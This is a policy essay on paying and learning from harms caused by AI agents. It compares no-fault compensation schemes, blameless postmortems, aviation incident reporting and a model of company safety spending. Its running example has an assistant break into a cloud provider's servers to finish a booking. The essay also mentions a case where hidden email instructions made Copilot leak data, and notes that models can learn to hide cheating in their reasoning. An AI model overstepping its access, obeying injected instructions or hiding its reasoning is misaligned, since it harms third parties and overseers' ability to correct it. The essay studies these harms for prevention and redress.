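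| US workers' compensation | Employers | An injury that arose from work | Not the employer, but outside companies | Against outside companies |
| US oil spill fund | Oil companies | A loss that the spill caused | Yes, until the fund pays | Against the company responsible for the spill |
| UK self-driving car law | Vehicle owners, through premiums | An accident that the car caused while driving itself | Yes | Against the manufacturer or anyone else liable |

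### Vaccine injuries in the United States

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986 because it feared that lawsuits against manufacturers would cause vaccine shortages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), a tax of 75 cents on each dose pays for the awards, and one of eight court officers called special masters decides each claimant's petition against the health secretary.

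The Vaccine Injury Table lists the injuries associated with each of 16 vaccines and how soon they must appear. If someone's shoulder injury begins within 48 hours of a flu vaccination, for example, the injection is presumed to have caused it unless the government proves that something else did. In either case the claimant does not have to show that the manufacturer made a mistake, but for an injury outside the table, they need a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.

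Successful claimants receive money for medical care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering. If they accept the award, they can no longer sue the manufacturer, but they can reject it and go to court. Claimants who have waited 240 days without a decision can withdraw.

HRSA, the federal agency that reviews the medical records, reports in *Data & Statistics* (2026) that the programme decided 26,670 petitions between 1988 and 1 August 2026, found 13,310 of them (50 per cent) compensable and paid out about $5.6 billion. In the 2025 fiscal year, claimants won 1,049 of 1,307 decisions (80 per cent). The overall rate is lower partly because the court dismissed 4,342 petitions in 2011 and 2012 while clearing a backlog of petitions that blamed vaccines for autism.

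A decision takes two to three years on average. More than 3,400 petitions were pending in September 2025. The number filed each year had grown by 62 per cent in a decade, but the law still allows only eight special masters.

The programme also spends a lot on lawyers. In fiscal 2025 it paid $142.9 million to claimants and $63.8 million in legal fees and costs. The legal share was 31 per cent of the total, up from 9 per cent in 2015. These figures exclude the special masters' salaries and the government's own lawyers. Claimants don't have to argue about fault, but they and the government still argue about causation and the size of awards. About 60 per cent of compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury.

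Covid-19 vaccines fall under a separate federal fund, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which also pays regardless of fault. According to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), the program had decided 8,004 claims by 1 June 2026 and found 149 eligible, less than 2 per cent. Claimants have one year to file, must meet a demanding standard of scientific proof and cannot challenge a refusal in court. Some of the gap between the two funds may reflect weaker claims. Even so, promising victims of AI agents a no-fault fund guarantees them very little until lawmakers write the eligibility test.

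### Accidents in New Zealand

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) covers personal injury from almost any kind of accident. ACC's *Service Agreement 2025/26* describes five accounts, financed by levies and government money, which cannot subsidise one another. People file more than two million claims a year, mostly for minor injuries. ACC's *Injury claim statistics* reports 45,348 decisions to decline support in 2024, or roughly two for every hundred claims. It also reports NZ$2.9 billion in weekly payments to 163,266 people who could not work.

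The scheme also covers injuries from medical treatment. Until 2005, many patients had to show that a health professional had made an error. Now patients need to show that the treatment caused the injury and that the injury was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment. A surgical scar would not normally qualify, but accidental damage to a nerve might. In return, New Zealanders cannot sue for compensation over injuries the scheme covers. They can seek only exemplary damages, which punish outrageous conduct.

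ACC's *March 2026 Quarterly Performance Report* (2026) reports that 90.7 per cent of spending goes to clients or to services for them. When a claimant asks for a review, the claim takes 121 days on average to resolve, and 93 per cent of reviews end in ACC's favour. The comparison with the vaccine programme is a little unfair, because a sprained ankle is easier to assess than a neurological illness. ACC also benefits from its breadth, because it rarely matters whether someone broke an arm at work, on the road or at home, except in choosing which account pays. Treatment injuries are harder because ACC has to separate the effects of the treatment from those of the original illness.

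A scheme like ACC would pay Alice's victims nothing, because it covers only personal injuries, and their losses were a cloud provider's downtime and money taken by identity thieves.

### The workers' compensation bargain

Workers' compensation covers medical care and part of the lost wages of employees injured at work, whoever was at fault. In exchange, employees normally cannot sue their employer for negligence. The payments generally don't cover pain and suffering. In the United States, each state sets its own rules and benefits, and most employers buy insurance to pay the benefits.

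These payments can be too small, as Gladys Escola found after the Coca-Cola bottle exploded. She could still sue the bottler because the bargain protected only her employer.

Giving up a lawsuit would often be worthwhile for Z. Suppose Z would have to spend $30,000 on lawyers and experts for a 20 per cent chance of proving negligence and recovering its $40,000 loss. The lawsuit would recover only $8,000 on average, so Z would be much better off with a guaranteed payment of even half its loss. A victim with strong evidence of recklessness might do better in court.

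Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* sketches a federal statute for AI on this model. The statute would override state tort claims and have an administrative agency pay fixed benefits, including some for non-financial harm. Part of the argument is that health and disability insurers do not charge customers more for using risky AI products, so customers have little financial reason to avoid those products. Logue is concerned with physical harm, which people can insure against fairly easily, so the proposal suits a household robot better than an assistant that books classes.

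### Paying first and recovering later

The vaccine and workers' compensation schemes shield companies from lawsuits, but the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund leaves the company responsible for a spill liable. The oil industry finances the fund through a tax. Victims normally claim from the company first. If it doesn't settle within 90 days, they can turn to the fund, which pays them and then seeks repayment from the company. Haykel sees this as a way to pay victims quickly without losing the deterrent effect of liability.

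The oil spill law also covers purely financial losses. A hotel can claim for profits it lost because oil covered a public beach, even though nobody damaged the hotel itself. Z and the identity theft victims have losses of this kind, which product liability usually excludes. Lawmakers could explicitly include such losses in a scheme for agents.

Under the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident in Great Britain while driving itself, the insurer must pay for the injuries and most of the property damage. The victim doesn't have to prove that the owner was careless or that the software was defective. Once it has paid, the insurer can claim against anyone else liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. The insurer then has to prove negligence or a defect, but it has lawyers, engineers and many similar claims to learn from.

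Under the act, owners who make prohibited changes to the car's software, or knowingly fail to install a safety-critical update, can lose their own cover. If the car injures somebody else, the insurer still pays that person and may recover the money from the owner.

Nobody yet knows how well this works in practice, because the government had not listed any car as self-driving under the act by the end of 2025. It also depends on Britain's requirement, in place since 1930, that drivers carry insurance, and no such rule applies to AI agents. Lawmakers who wanted one would have to decide which agents it covered. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief that draws on British law for automated vehicles, suggests sorting agents by autonomy. The rule could then exempt an agent that needs approval for every step, but not a computer-use agent that acts overnight.

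### A state-backed fund for AI experiments

Ha-Chi Tran's *Who Foots the Bill?* (2025) proposed that governments back a no-fault fund for people harmed in AI regulatory sandboxes. In these programmes, companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision, with some of the usual rules relaxed. Tran compared five programmes and found that participating companies usually remained liable for harm, while the government's own liability was unclear. Utah's law explicitly exempts the state from liability.

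Tran's strongest argument is that a government running a sandbox helps create the risk, because it sets the terms of the experiment and may waive rules or fines. Waiving a safety rule can also hurt victims in court, where a common way to prove negligence is to show that the company broke such a rule. It seems fair for the public to bear part of the cost of an experiment that its government approved.

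Tran also argues that a fund would spare victims from having to explain an opaque AI system, increase public trust and help small companies that could not afford a large claim, especially in poorer countries. The vaccine programme is the precedent. By 1984, lawsuits had left only one American manufacturer of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. Tran accepts that liability rules have not been shown to hold back AI, so the case for protecting companies is currently weaker for AI than it was for vaccines.

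*Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) leaves open whether the fund would replace lawsuits or supplement them, whether governments could afford it, and how they would share the cost with industry. A fund that replaced lawsuits and ran on taxes would move the whole cost from companies to the public.

Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) takes seriously the objection that state-backed compensation could leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits, and that AI products are not clearly a public good as vaccines are. Tran finds that few scholars want the state to underwrite such schemes fully unless it is deeply involved in the risky activity, as in a sandbox. Company Y sold Alice's assistant commercially, outside any sandbox, so Tran's fund would not pay her victims.

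For wider use, Tran points to the layered cover for nuclear accidents. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators bought private insurance up to a limit, and the federal government guaranteed compensation above it. Congress later replaced most of the government's layer with a pool that every operator pays into after a serious accident.

### A pilot for unauthorised payments

Haykel would start with a much smaller pilot scheme, which could cover unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount by financial AI agents. Administrators could use the experience to design broader schemes. Payments suit a pilot because the loss is already in dollars and a bank has a record of it. The $31.43 that OpenAI's Operator agent spent on eggs might fall below the minimum, but thousands of such purchases would not be trivial. A pilot should therefore let a provider's customers claim together.

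Payment companies already do something similar. In the UK, they generally bear the loss from unauthorised payments, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. But when an agent makes a mistake, it is unclear whether the customer, developer, payment company or merchant bears the loss.

The hardest part of the pilot would be deciding what "unauthorised" means. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) describes customers who give an agent standing goals, such as booking the cheapest journey that meets their preferences, and never see the individual payments. If the agent buys a cheap ticket that arrives at three in the morning, the customer authorised the agent but would probably have refused the ticket. A fund that refunded every disappointing purchase would soon be covering customers' dissatisfaction as well as unauthorised payments.

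A workable test would compare the payment with limits the customer set beforehand, such as a maximum price, a list of permitted sellers and a ban on subscriptions. Payments outside the limits would qualify automatically. If the provider never asked the customer to set limits, the scheme could presume that a disputed payment was unauthorised, which would give providers a reason to ask.

### Where AI agents differ from vaccines and cars

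A no-fault fund still has to establish what caused the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms from AI are difficult to trace to specific design choices, but a fund can avoid most of this difficulty because it only has to establish that an AI agent broke into Z's servers, not why the model did it.

It can be hard to prove that an agent was responsible for a break-in, because a human hacker and an agent may leave similar traces. If a fund pays only for intrusions by agents, every victim of a human hacker has a reason to blame an agent. New Zealand avoids most such disputes by covering nearly all accidents. A fund could likewise cover all computer break-ins, but then either agent providers would pay for harm done by human hackers or everyone else would pay for harm done by agents. It would probably be cheaper to require agents to identify themselves to the services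 they use and providers to keep logs.

Agents also cause very different kinds of harm, so a fixed schedule is difficult to write. The vaccine table covers 16 vaccines and a limited number of injuries. An agent can leak a document, delete a database, make a bad trade or take somebody's place in a queue. Haykel therefore wants separate schedules for different categories, such as unauthorised transactions and business disruption. A schedule could set standard payments for small, common harms, such as $200 for replacing cards and dealing with banks after a leak, and base payments for larger claims on documented losses. It could also list presumptions about cause, which make the vaccine table useful.

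Someone has to update the schedule, and that can become political. The US government added shoulder injuries to the Vaccine Injury Table in 2017, issued a rule in January 2021 to remove them, and later rescinded that rule. Providers would similarly lobby over a schedule for AI agents.

Data on losses from agents are scarce too. Officials can estimate what a vaccine levy must raise because manufacturers distributed more than 5 billion doses from 2006 to 2024 and the programme compensated about one person per million doses. Nobody has comparable figures for agents, and a new model may behave so differently that last year's losses do little to predict this year's. Haykel suggests a federal incident-reporting programme, which would help. The nuclear pool avoids the problem for rare disasters by collecting much of the money after the loss, when its size is known.

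Safe companies may also refuse to join a voluntary fund. Suppose three providers of equal size cause expected losses of $1 million, $2 million and $6 million a year, and a fund charges each of them $3 million. The two safer providers would save money by leaving. If the safest one leaves, the charge for the others rises to $4 million, and the second-safest has even more reason to leave. Once it leaves too, the fund insures only the most dangerous provider and charges it $6 million.

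Compulsory membership prevents this. Lawmakers could also put companies that stay out at a legal disadvantage, as Texas does with workers' compensation. Private employers there can opt out, but those that do lose several standard defences if an injured employee sues them, including the argument that the employee was careless too. Another option is experience rating, which bases each company's contribution on its own record of harm and also affects how careful companies are.

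### A scheme for Alice's case

A scheme for Alice's victims could combine compulsory insurance, like Britain's for cars, with an industry pool that pays when no insurer can. Every company that supplies computer-use agents to the public would have to insure them against harm to outsiders.

Company Y pays premiums to an insurer. Expected losses of $2 million a year come to $10 per customer for compensation alone. If the scheme were as efficient as ACC, which spends about 91 per cent of its money on claimants, the total would be about $11 per customer. If lawyers took 31 per cent of spending, as in the vaccine programme, it would be about $14.50. Y also pays the first $10,000 of each incident itself.

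Y cannot assume that its ordinary business insurance would cover a break-in by its own agent. *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests that product liability or professional policies may cover some harms from agents, but that harm from an agent drifting from its instructions may need a special addition to the policy. The law should therefore specify the minimum cover.

**Claim.** Z and the people whose data leaked both file claims with a single office. Z tells those people where to claim when it notifies them of the leak. The office uses the agent's identity and Y's logs to trace the agent to Y, so the victims do not have to know that Y exists.

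**Eligibility.** Z shows that an agent entered its servers without permission and provides records of its $40,000 loss. The identity theft victims have more trouble proving their claims, because the thieves might have got their details from another leak. The schedule could presume a link if a person's details were in the exposed documents and the theft happened within a year. The insurer could rebut this by showing, for instance, that the thieves were using the person's card before the leak.

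Y's insurer pays Z $40,000 and the other victims $60,000. It has perhaps 60 days to pay claims that meet the schedule, but it should pay for warnings and replacement cards immediately, since they cost less than the thefts they prevent. Victims who accept full compensation transfer their legal claims to the insurer, but they can reject an offer they think is too low and sue.

After paying, the insurer can claim from the developer, or from Y if Y was reckless. Contracts between the companies cannot remove this right of recourse. The insurer has no claim against Alice, who only asked for a gym class, but it would have one against a user who told the agent to break in.

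The victims receive $100,000 in each of these versions of the case:

| What happened | Who pays the victims | Who bears the cost in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone took reasonable care | Y's insurer | Insurer $90,000, Y $10,000 |
| An arbitrator finds the developer 30 per cent responsible | Y's insurer | Insurer $60,000, developer $30,000, Y $10,000 |
| Y had switched off the approval step despite earlier break-ins | Y's insurer | Y, as far as it can pay |
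| Y had no insurance and is bankrupt | The pool | All insured providers |
| Alice's nephew ran an open-weight model at home, and nobody can trace him | The pool | All insured providers |

The last two versions are unfair to careful providers, who pay for agents they did not supply. British motorists accept a similar burden, because insurers jointly pay the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers and pass on the cost in premiums. Developers that release open-weight models should arguably also contribute to the pool, since their models make some of these claims more likely.

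A flaw shared by many agents would test the scheme much more severely. If it caused 1,000 break-ins like Alice's in one week, the victims would lose $100 million, as much as Y's agents would normally cost outsiders in 50 years. Y's insurer might cover the first $10 million, and the pool could collect the other $90 million from all providers afterwards, or 90 cents for each of their 100 million subscribers. But 100,000 break-ins would cost $10 billion, or about $100 per subscriber, and some providers would go bankrupt before paying their share. Lawmakers would have to decide beforehand whether to cap what victims receive or make taxpayers cover the rest.

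## Blameless postmortems and protected incident reports

An insurer can pay Alice's victims $100,000 without knowing why the assistant broke into cloud provider Z's servers. But unless somebody finds the cause and fixes it, the assistant may do it again the next time a document is unavailable. The people who know most about the cause often have the most to fear from explaining it. Software companies try to address this problem with blameless postmortems, which are written reviews meant to find the causes of a failure and ways to fix them without punishing individuals. In aviation, the law also prevents regulators from using some incident reports to punish the people who made them.

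### How Google reviews an outage

The engineers who keep Google's services running decide in advance which events will require a postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists common triggers, including any loss of data, an outage that users notice, a repair that takes too long and a failure of the monitoring system. Anyone with a stake in an incident can also request a postmortem. Because the triggers already exist, calling for a postmortem is not an accusation, and a manager cannot easily skip an embarrassing one.

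The postmortem's writers then describe the incident, whom it affected, what contributed to it and what people did to limit the damage. They assume everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. If an engineer ran a harmful command, they try to find out why the command looked right at the time and why the software accepted it. Senior engineers check the draft before the team shares it more widely.

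A companion chapter in the engineers' workbook, also called *Postmortem Culture*, describes a real outage. Google was retiring a rack of machines, and its automated process erased their disks but then failed. When engineers ran the process again, the software found no machines left in the rack and produced an empty list, which a bug caused it to treat as a list of every machine of that type. Within minutes it had erased the disks of all those machines worldwide. Users noticed only a slight slowdown, but reinstalling the machines took two days.

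Google's postmortem concentrated on the software rather than blaming whoever ran the process a second time. One fix was an alert for when more than a set share of machines goes out of service. The workbook contrasts this postmortem with a deliberately bad one that names culprits and proposes to "make humans less error-prone", which nobody could carry out or check.

In a good postmortem, every fix has an owner, a priority, a tracking number and an end state that somebody can verify. Google does not list a deadline among these, but adding one makes it obvious when a fix is late. Here is what the list might look like for Alice's case:

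| Fix | Owner | How to tell it is done | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block access to unfamiliar systems when the user cannot be reached | Company Y's permissions engineer | The agent stops in all 1,000 simulated outages | 7 days |
| Train the model to wait or give up when a document is unavailable | Developer's agent safety lead | Attempted break-ins fall below an agreed rate with the block switched off | 90 days |
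| Show agents a clear maintenance notice and a contact address | Z's service manager | A test agent receives both during planned maintenance | 30 days |

Z's manager is assigned a fix even though Z was a victim, and Y's permissions engineer may have joined the company after the break-in. The list therefore assigns the part of the remedial duty that involves correcting the cause, without assigning blame. Google also warns that if companies reward engineers for writing postmortems but not for finishing the fixes, the fixes may not get done.

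However, Y can assign tasks only to its own staff. Getting the developer and Z to accept their tasks requires a contract, a law or enough goodwill to hold a joint review.

### Where just culture draws the line

Assuming good intentions is a sensible way to start an investigation, but the assumption is sometimes false. Aviation uses a more guarded principle called just culture. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) made it part of the European Union's rules on reporting civil aviation incidents. Under its definition, front-line staff are not punished for actions and decisions that fit their experience and training, but this protection does not cover gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

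Britain kept a version of the regulation after leaving the EU. Under its Article 16, *Protection of the information source*, people lose protection if they commit wilful misconduct. They also lose it if they seriously disregard an obvious risk in a way that involves a profound professional failure and either causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises aviation safety. Every aviation organisation must consult staff representatives and adopt internal rules that put just culture into practice.

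Suppose one of Y's engineers never tested what the assistant does when a document is unavailable, because the company's test plan did not include outages. Just culture would protect that engineer, but not a manager who knew about earlier break-ins and still switched off the approval step to speed up bookings.

Many cases lie between these two, because punishment requires a much worse failure than negligence does. An engineer who skips an easy and useful precaution may fail the Learned Hand test but still fall far short of a profound professional failure. Y could then owe Z compensation for the mistake while the engineer keeps their job and a clean record. These results are consistent because compensation and punishment serve different purposes.

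### Immunity for American pilots

In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction, descended too early on the way into Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

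The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. The programme received no reports in six months, according to a former director of its replacement, who spoke to the pilots' association AOPA. Pilots did not want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, and their union asked for the reports to go to a neutral party. NASA took over and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976.

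A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a form with a strip that identifies them. NASA stamps the strip, returns it as proof of filing and normally keeps no copy. It also removes other identifying details from the report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what the reporter gets in return. The FAA will not ask NASA for a report or use it to take enforcement action. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's licence if they meet these conditions:

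- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

A pilot who drifts off course and reports it within a week can avoid a penalty even if a controller noticed, but not if the pilot hit another aircraft. NASA passes reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice, without removing the names.

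A similar system for AI agents would protect a report that Y's assistant tried and failed to break into a server, but not a report on Alice's case, where the break-in succeeded and people lost money. The waiver also covers only the FAA's own penalties, so it is no defence against a claim for compensation.

### Britain's inspectors for self-driving cars

ASRS relies on voluntary reports, but some incidents need an investigator. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to appoint civil servants as inspectors of incidents involving automated vehicles. Under section 61, their main purpose is to identify, understand and reduce risks, and it is "no part of that purpose to establish blame or liability". Section 61 was not in force in September 2024, and in 2025 the law firm SHMA still described the act's central definitions as not in force (*Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one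 year on*).

Britain's 2018 law on self-driving cars makes an insurer pay the victim of a crash first. Once the law providing for inspectors also operates, victims will not need an inspector's findings to get paid, and inspectors will not have to worry about what their findings cost the manufacturer. This is the clearest existing example of separating repair from investigation, although nobody yet knows how well it will work.

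### Evidence that protection brings in more reports

Denmark provides the best evidence because it first removed confidentiality and then restored it. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007) says that the authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. In August 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory, confidential and non-punitive. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) says that reports about flight operations rose by more than 75 per cent over the next two years, and that reports of all kinds totalled 3,617 in 2002.

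Both are before-and-after comparisons with no control group. The rise is also hard to interpret because the new law made it illegal not to report, which may explain part of the increase. The earlier fall is stronger evidence because reporting was voluntary both before and after it.

Patient Safety and Quality Healthcare's *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (2007) suggests that fear is only part of the reason staff withhold information about incidents. Dekker and Laursen spent two years following an unnamed organisation with 1,400 employees as it replaced reports to line managers with confidential reports to a safety team. They found that the number of reports rose and their content improved, but relied mainly on interviews and the organisation's own documents. Under the old system, staff had been quite willing to give a brief account of their mistake and accept a reprimand,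 which spared them further questions. One admitted that, with the line manager's encouragement, they had not told the truth about an incident. After the change, staff reported more mainly because they thought it could "make a difference". A company that promises not to punish anyone may therefore still receive little information from staff if it never fixes the problems they report.

Protection does not guarantee participation either. Wei and Heim (2026) point out in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that NASA runs a similar system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. They doubt the ASRS model would transfer easily to AI, where companies compete fiercely, have few unions to help run such a scheme, and sell products used in many different industries.

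### Evidence that more reports make people safer

Showing that reporting prevents harm is much harder. Denmark ran a campaign in autumn 2002 against runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. In Christensen's figures, reported incursions in private flying rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. Reports of all kinds averaged about 3,700 a year, slightly above the 2002 figure, so a general collapse in reporting probably does not explain the fall. But pilots may have become less likely to report incursions in particular. The incursions were also concentrated at one airport with a complicated layout, where other changes could have reduced them.

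NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts more than 2.3 million reports to ASRS and over 8,150 safety alerts. It credits the system with a large part in a 1981 rule against distracting pilots at critical moments. None of this measures a reduction in accidents, and NASA accepts that the number prevented is unknowable. Google says its postmortems have led to fewer outages but gives no figures. When a similar failure occurred three years after the disk erasure, its engineers found that the earlier fixes had greatly limited the damage. This is useful testimony from people who know the system, but there is no comparison with a company that did things differently.

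Reports can rise because people have become more candid or because more has gone wrong. In the 1980s, the FAA cited falling numbers of near collisions as a sign that flying had remained safe after a controllers' strike, but a consumer group found that many reports had never entered the database. Moore (1987) recounts in *Aviation Safety* that the FAA then raised its 1984 figure from 299 to 589. After the agency tightened its procedures, pilots and crews reported 758 near collisions in 1985, yet there were 24 mid-air collisions that year, the second-lowest total in 20 years.

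A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. Monthly reports to an American charter flight programme dropped from 210 to 146 in the first half of 2025, and ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) gives safer flying and lower participation as possible reasons. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) concludes that its reports were good for showing where risks were concentrated but could not yet measure how much the risk had changed.

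A rise in incident reports can mean that companies have become more open or that their AI agents have become more dangerous. Regulators could better tell which by comparing the reports with a count that doesn't depend on companies' candour, such as claims to a no-fault insurer. If reported near misses triple in a year while insurers keep paying about ten claims per million agent tasks, companies have probably become more open. If the claim rate triples too, the agents have probably become more dangerous. The comparison is imperfect because victims don't notice every harm, but it would be better than judging a company by its number of reports, which encourages it to submit fewer.

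### Why "the model erred" is not a cause

An investigator who concluded only that the model made a bad decision in Alice's case would be right, but would not have identified what to change. A finding of "human error" has the same weakness, and Dekker and Laursen treat it as the start of an investigation rather than its conclusion.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods used to investigate human error. Investigators first determine whether an AI agent went wrong in observing, understanding, deciding or acting, and then trace the mistake to earlier system and contextual factors. System factors include the model's training, its standing instructions and the software around it. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available at the time.

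In Alice's case, the mistake was deciding to break in instead of waiting. The document was unavailable, the user was asleep and the class might soon fill up. The system had no block outside the model, and the model's training may have rewarded finishing tasks too strongly. Company Y can add the block, and the developer can change the training.

Different causes can also produce the same mistake. Researchers discovered in 2025 that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Better labelling of outside text might fix the first problem but not the second.

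Google's engineers write that you can't fix people, only the systems around them. Developers can retrain an agent's model, though, so changing the model is a legitimate fix. But retraining needs a target, and it can have side effects. In April 2025, OpenAI made several changes to its GPT-4o model that looked beneficial separately but together may have made it excessively flattering. An investigator would need a record of all the changes to determine whether they did.

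### Records for investigating an agent

A model's account of its own actions after an incident is less reliable than a pilot's, so investigators of AI incidents depend much more on records made at the time. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what companies should record about agents that attackers have compromised. Most of the list also applies to accidents like Alice's. The table combines it with the recommendations from Ezell and colleagues.

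| Record | What to keep | What it could settle in Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and messages | Standing instructions, the user's requests and any outside text the agent read | Whether Alice's instruction to ask first reached the model |
| Reasoning text | Everything the model generated before acting | Whether the text classed the break-in as high-impact |
| Tool calls | Tool versions, exact inputs, replies and errors | How the agent got in, and what Z's servers told it about the maintenance |
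| Versions and settings | The exact model and software versions, with a log of recent changes | Whether an update introduced the behaviour |
| Memory | What the agent read from and wrote to its stored notes | Whether it had learned a way round blocked pages from an earlier task |
| Identity and autonomy | Credentials, who delegated the task, and which approvals were required and given | Whether the agent skipped an approval step or never had one |

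Ezell and colleagues note that penalising a model in training for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the cheating. Similarly, reprimands in Dekker and Laursen's organisation produced tidy confessions and little information. A developer that wants to use a model's reasoning text as evidence should therefore avoid training the model to make that text look good.

Companies also have to keep the records for long enough. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers have nothing stored. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the logs it requires, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may pass before anyone recognises a slow-building attack. Identity thieves might also wait longer than that before using the details that leaked from Z. Companies could delete most logs on schedule but preserve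 everything relevant as soon as an incident meets a trigger for a postmortem.

Full logs would contain Alice's card details and perhaps the developer's trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted version in the incident report and giving investigators the rest on request.

### Blamelessness and the victims

A blameless postmortem protects Y's engineers from being punished by Y, but it does not pay Z $40,000. If a law also kept the postmortem out of court, Z might lose the best evidence that Y had been careless, and Y could present the secrecy as a contribution to safety. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. A regulator that works closely with companies to encourage reporting may also become too friendly with them.

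A law can stop people from using a report for punishment without cancelling the duty to compensate. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) already protects the report but not the underlying facts, so the FAA can act on evidence it obtains elsewhere. A law for AI agents could similarly protect an engineer's account and analysis while giving victims and insurers access to the logs, which existed before anyone wrote a report.

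Protecting postmortems works much better with no-fault repair than when victims must prove negligence. Suppose Y's postmortem contains the only clear explanation of how a skipped safety test led to the break-in. If Z has to prove negligence, protecting the postmortem could cost Z its whole $40,000. If Y's insurer must pay regardless of fault, Z can prove its claim with the logs and its own accounts. Protection may still make it harder for the insurer to recover money from a careless developer, but the insurer can hire engineers to study the logs, and it can bear the loss better than Z if they find nothing.

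The case for protecting companies is less clear than the case for protecting their employees. A pilot who reports a mistake risks a career, whereas Y mainly risks money and has engineers and lawyers to defend it. Employees need protection from dismissal and personal penalties, but a narrower rule may be enough for companies, such as a lower fine for prompt reporting and a higher one for concealment. Wei and Heim also cite evidence that companies afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. Giving victims access to logs could make this worse, so a law that does so should also require companies to keep a minimum set of records.

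Removing names will protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots fly the same routes, but a report that describes an AI assistant's tools, model and failure may be enough to identify a single company. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest publishing broad categories instead of detailed stories, which hides the company but also removes some of what others could learn. One compromise would be to give investigators the full account, send specific warnings to companies with similar agents, and publish only the categories. People whose data leaked would still need a direct warning with enough detail to protect themselves, even if it made the company easy to identify.

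## Whether guaranteed repair makes companies less careful

If an insurer or a fund always pays the victims, the company behind an AI agent may have less reason to prevent further harm. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency of people who are protected against a loss to take less care to avoid it. How serious the problem would be depends on how much of the cost the company eventually pays.

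### A model of how much care a company takes

The standard model comes from the economist Steven Shavell. A company spends x on safety, and a harm of size H then occurs with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The best level of spending for society minimizes the sum of safety spending and expected harm, x + p(x)H.

Suppose a small provider's agent could do $100,000 of harm to outsiders. The chance of this happening in a year is 10 per cent if the provider spends nothing on safety, 5 per cent if it spends $2,000 and 3 per cent if it spends $5,000. Safety spending plus expected harm comes to $10,000, $7,000 and $8,000 respectively. The best choice is therefore to spend $2,000, since another $3,000 would prevent only $2,000 of expected harm.

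The provider looks only at its own costs, which depend on the rule:

| Rule | Provider's expected cost if it spends $0 | If it spends $2,000 | If it spends $5,000 | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10,000 | $7,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Negligence, with $2,000 as reasonable care | $10,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Fund with a flat fee of $10,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 | $15,000 | $0 |
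| Fund that charges the provider half of its losses | $5,000 | $4,500 | $6,500 | $2,000 |
| Strict liability, but the provider has only $30,000 to lose | $3,000 | $3,500 | $5,900 | $0 |

Strict liability makes the provider bear the whole cost, so its cheapest choice is also the best one for society. Negligence leads to the same choice if courts require providers to spend $2,000 on care, though victims then bear the remaining $5,000 of expected harm. But if victims can prove carelessness only one time in ten, a careless provider expects to pay $1,000, less than the $2,000 cost of care.

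Under the flat fee, a provider gains nothing by spending on safety. If every member of the fund spent $2,000 on safety, the fee could fall to $5,000 and each would save $3,000 a year. But one provider among hundreds barely affects the fee, so each does better by spending nothing.

A fund can restore the incentive to be careful by charging each provider a share of the losses it causes. Spending $2,000 to prevent $5,000 of expected losses saves a provider money only if its share is above 40 per cent. In the scheme for Alice's case, Company Y would pay $10,000 towards each incident, which is only 10 per cent of her victims' losses. That would be too little by itself, so the scheme would also need premiums that reflect safety, or effective recourse.

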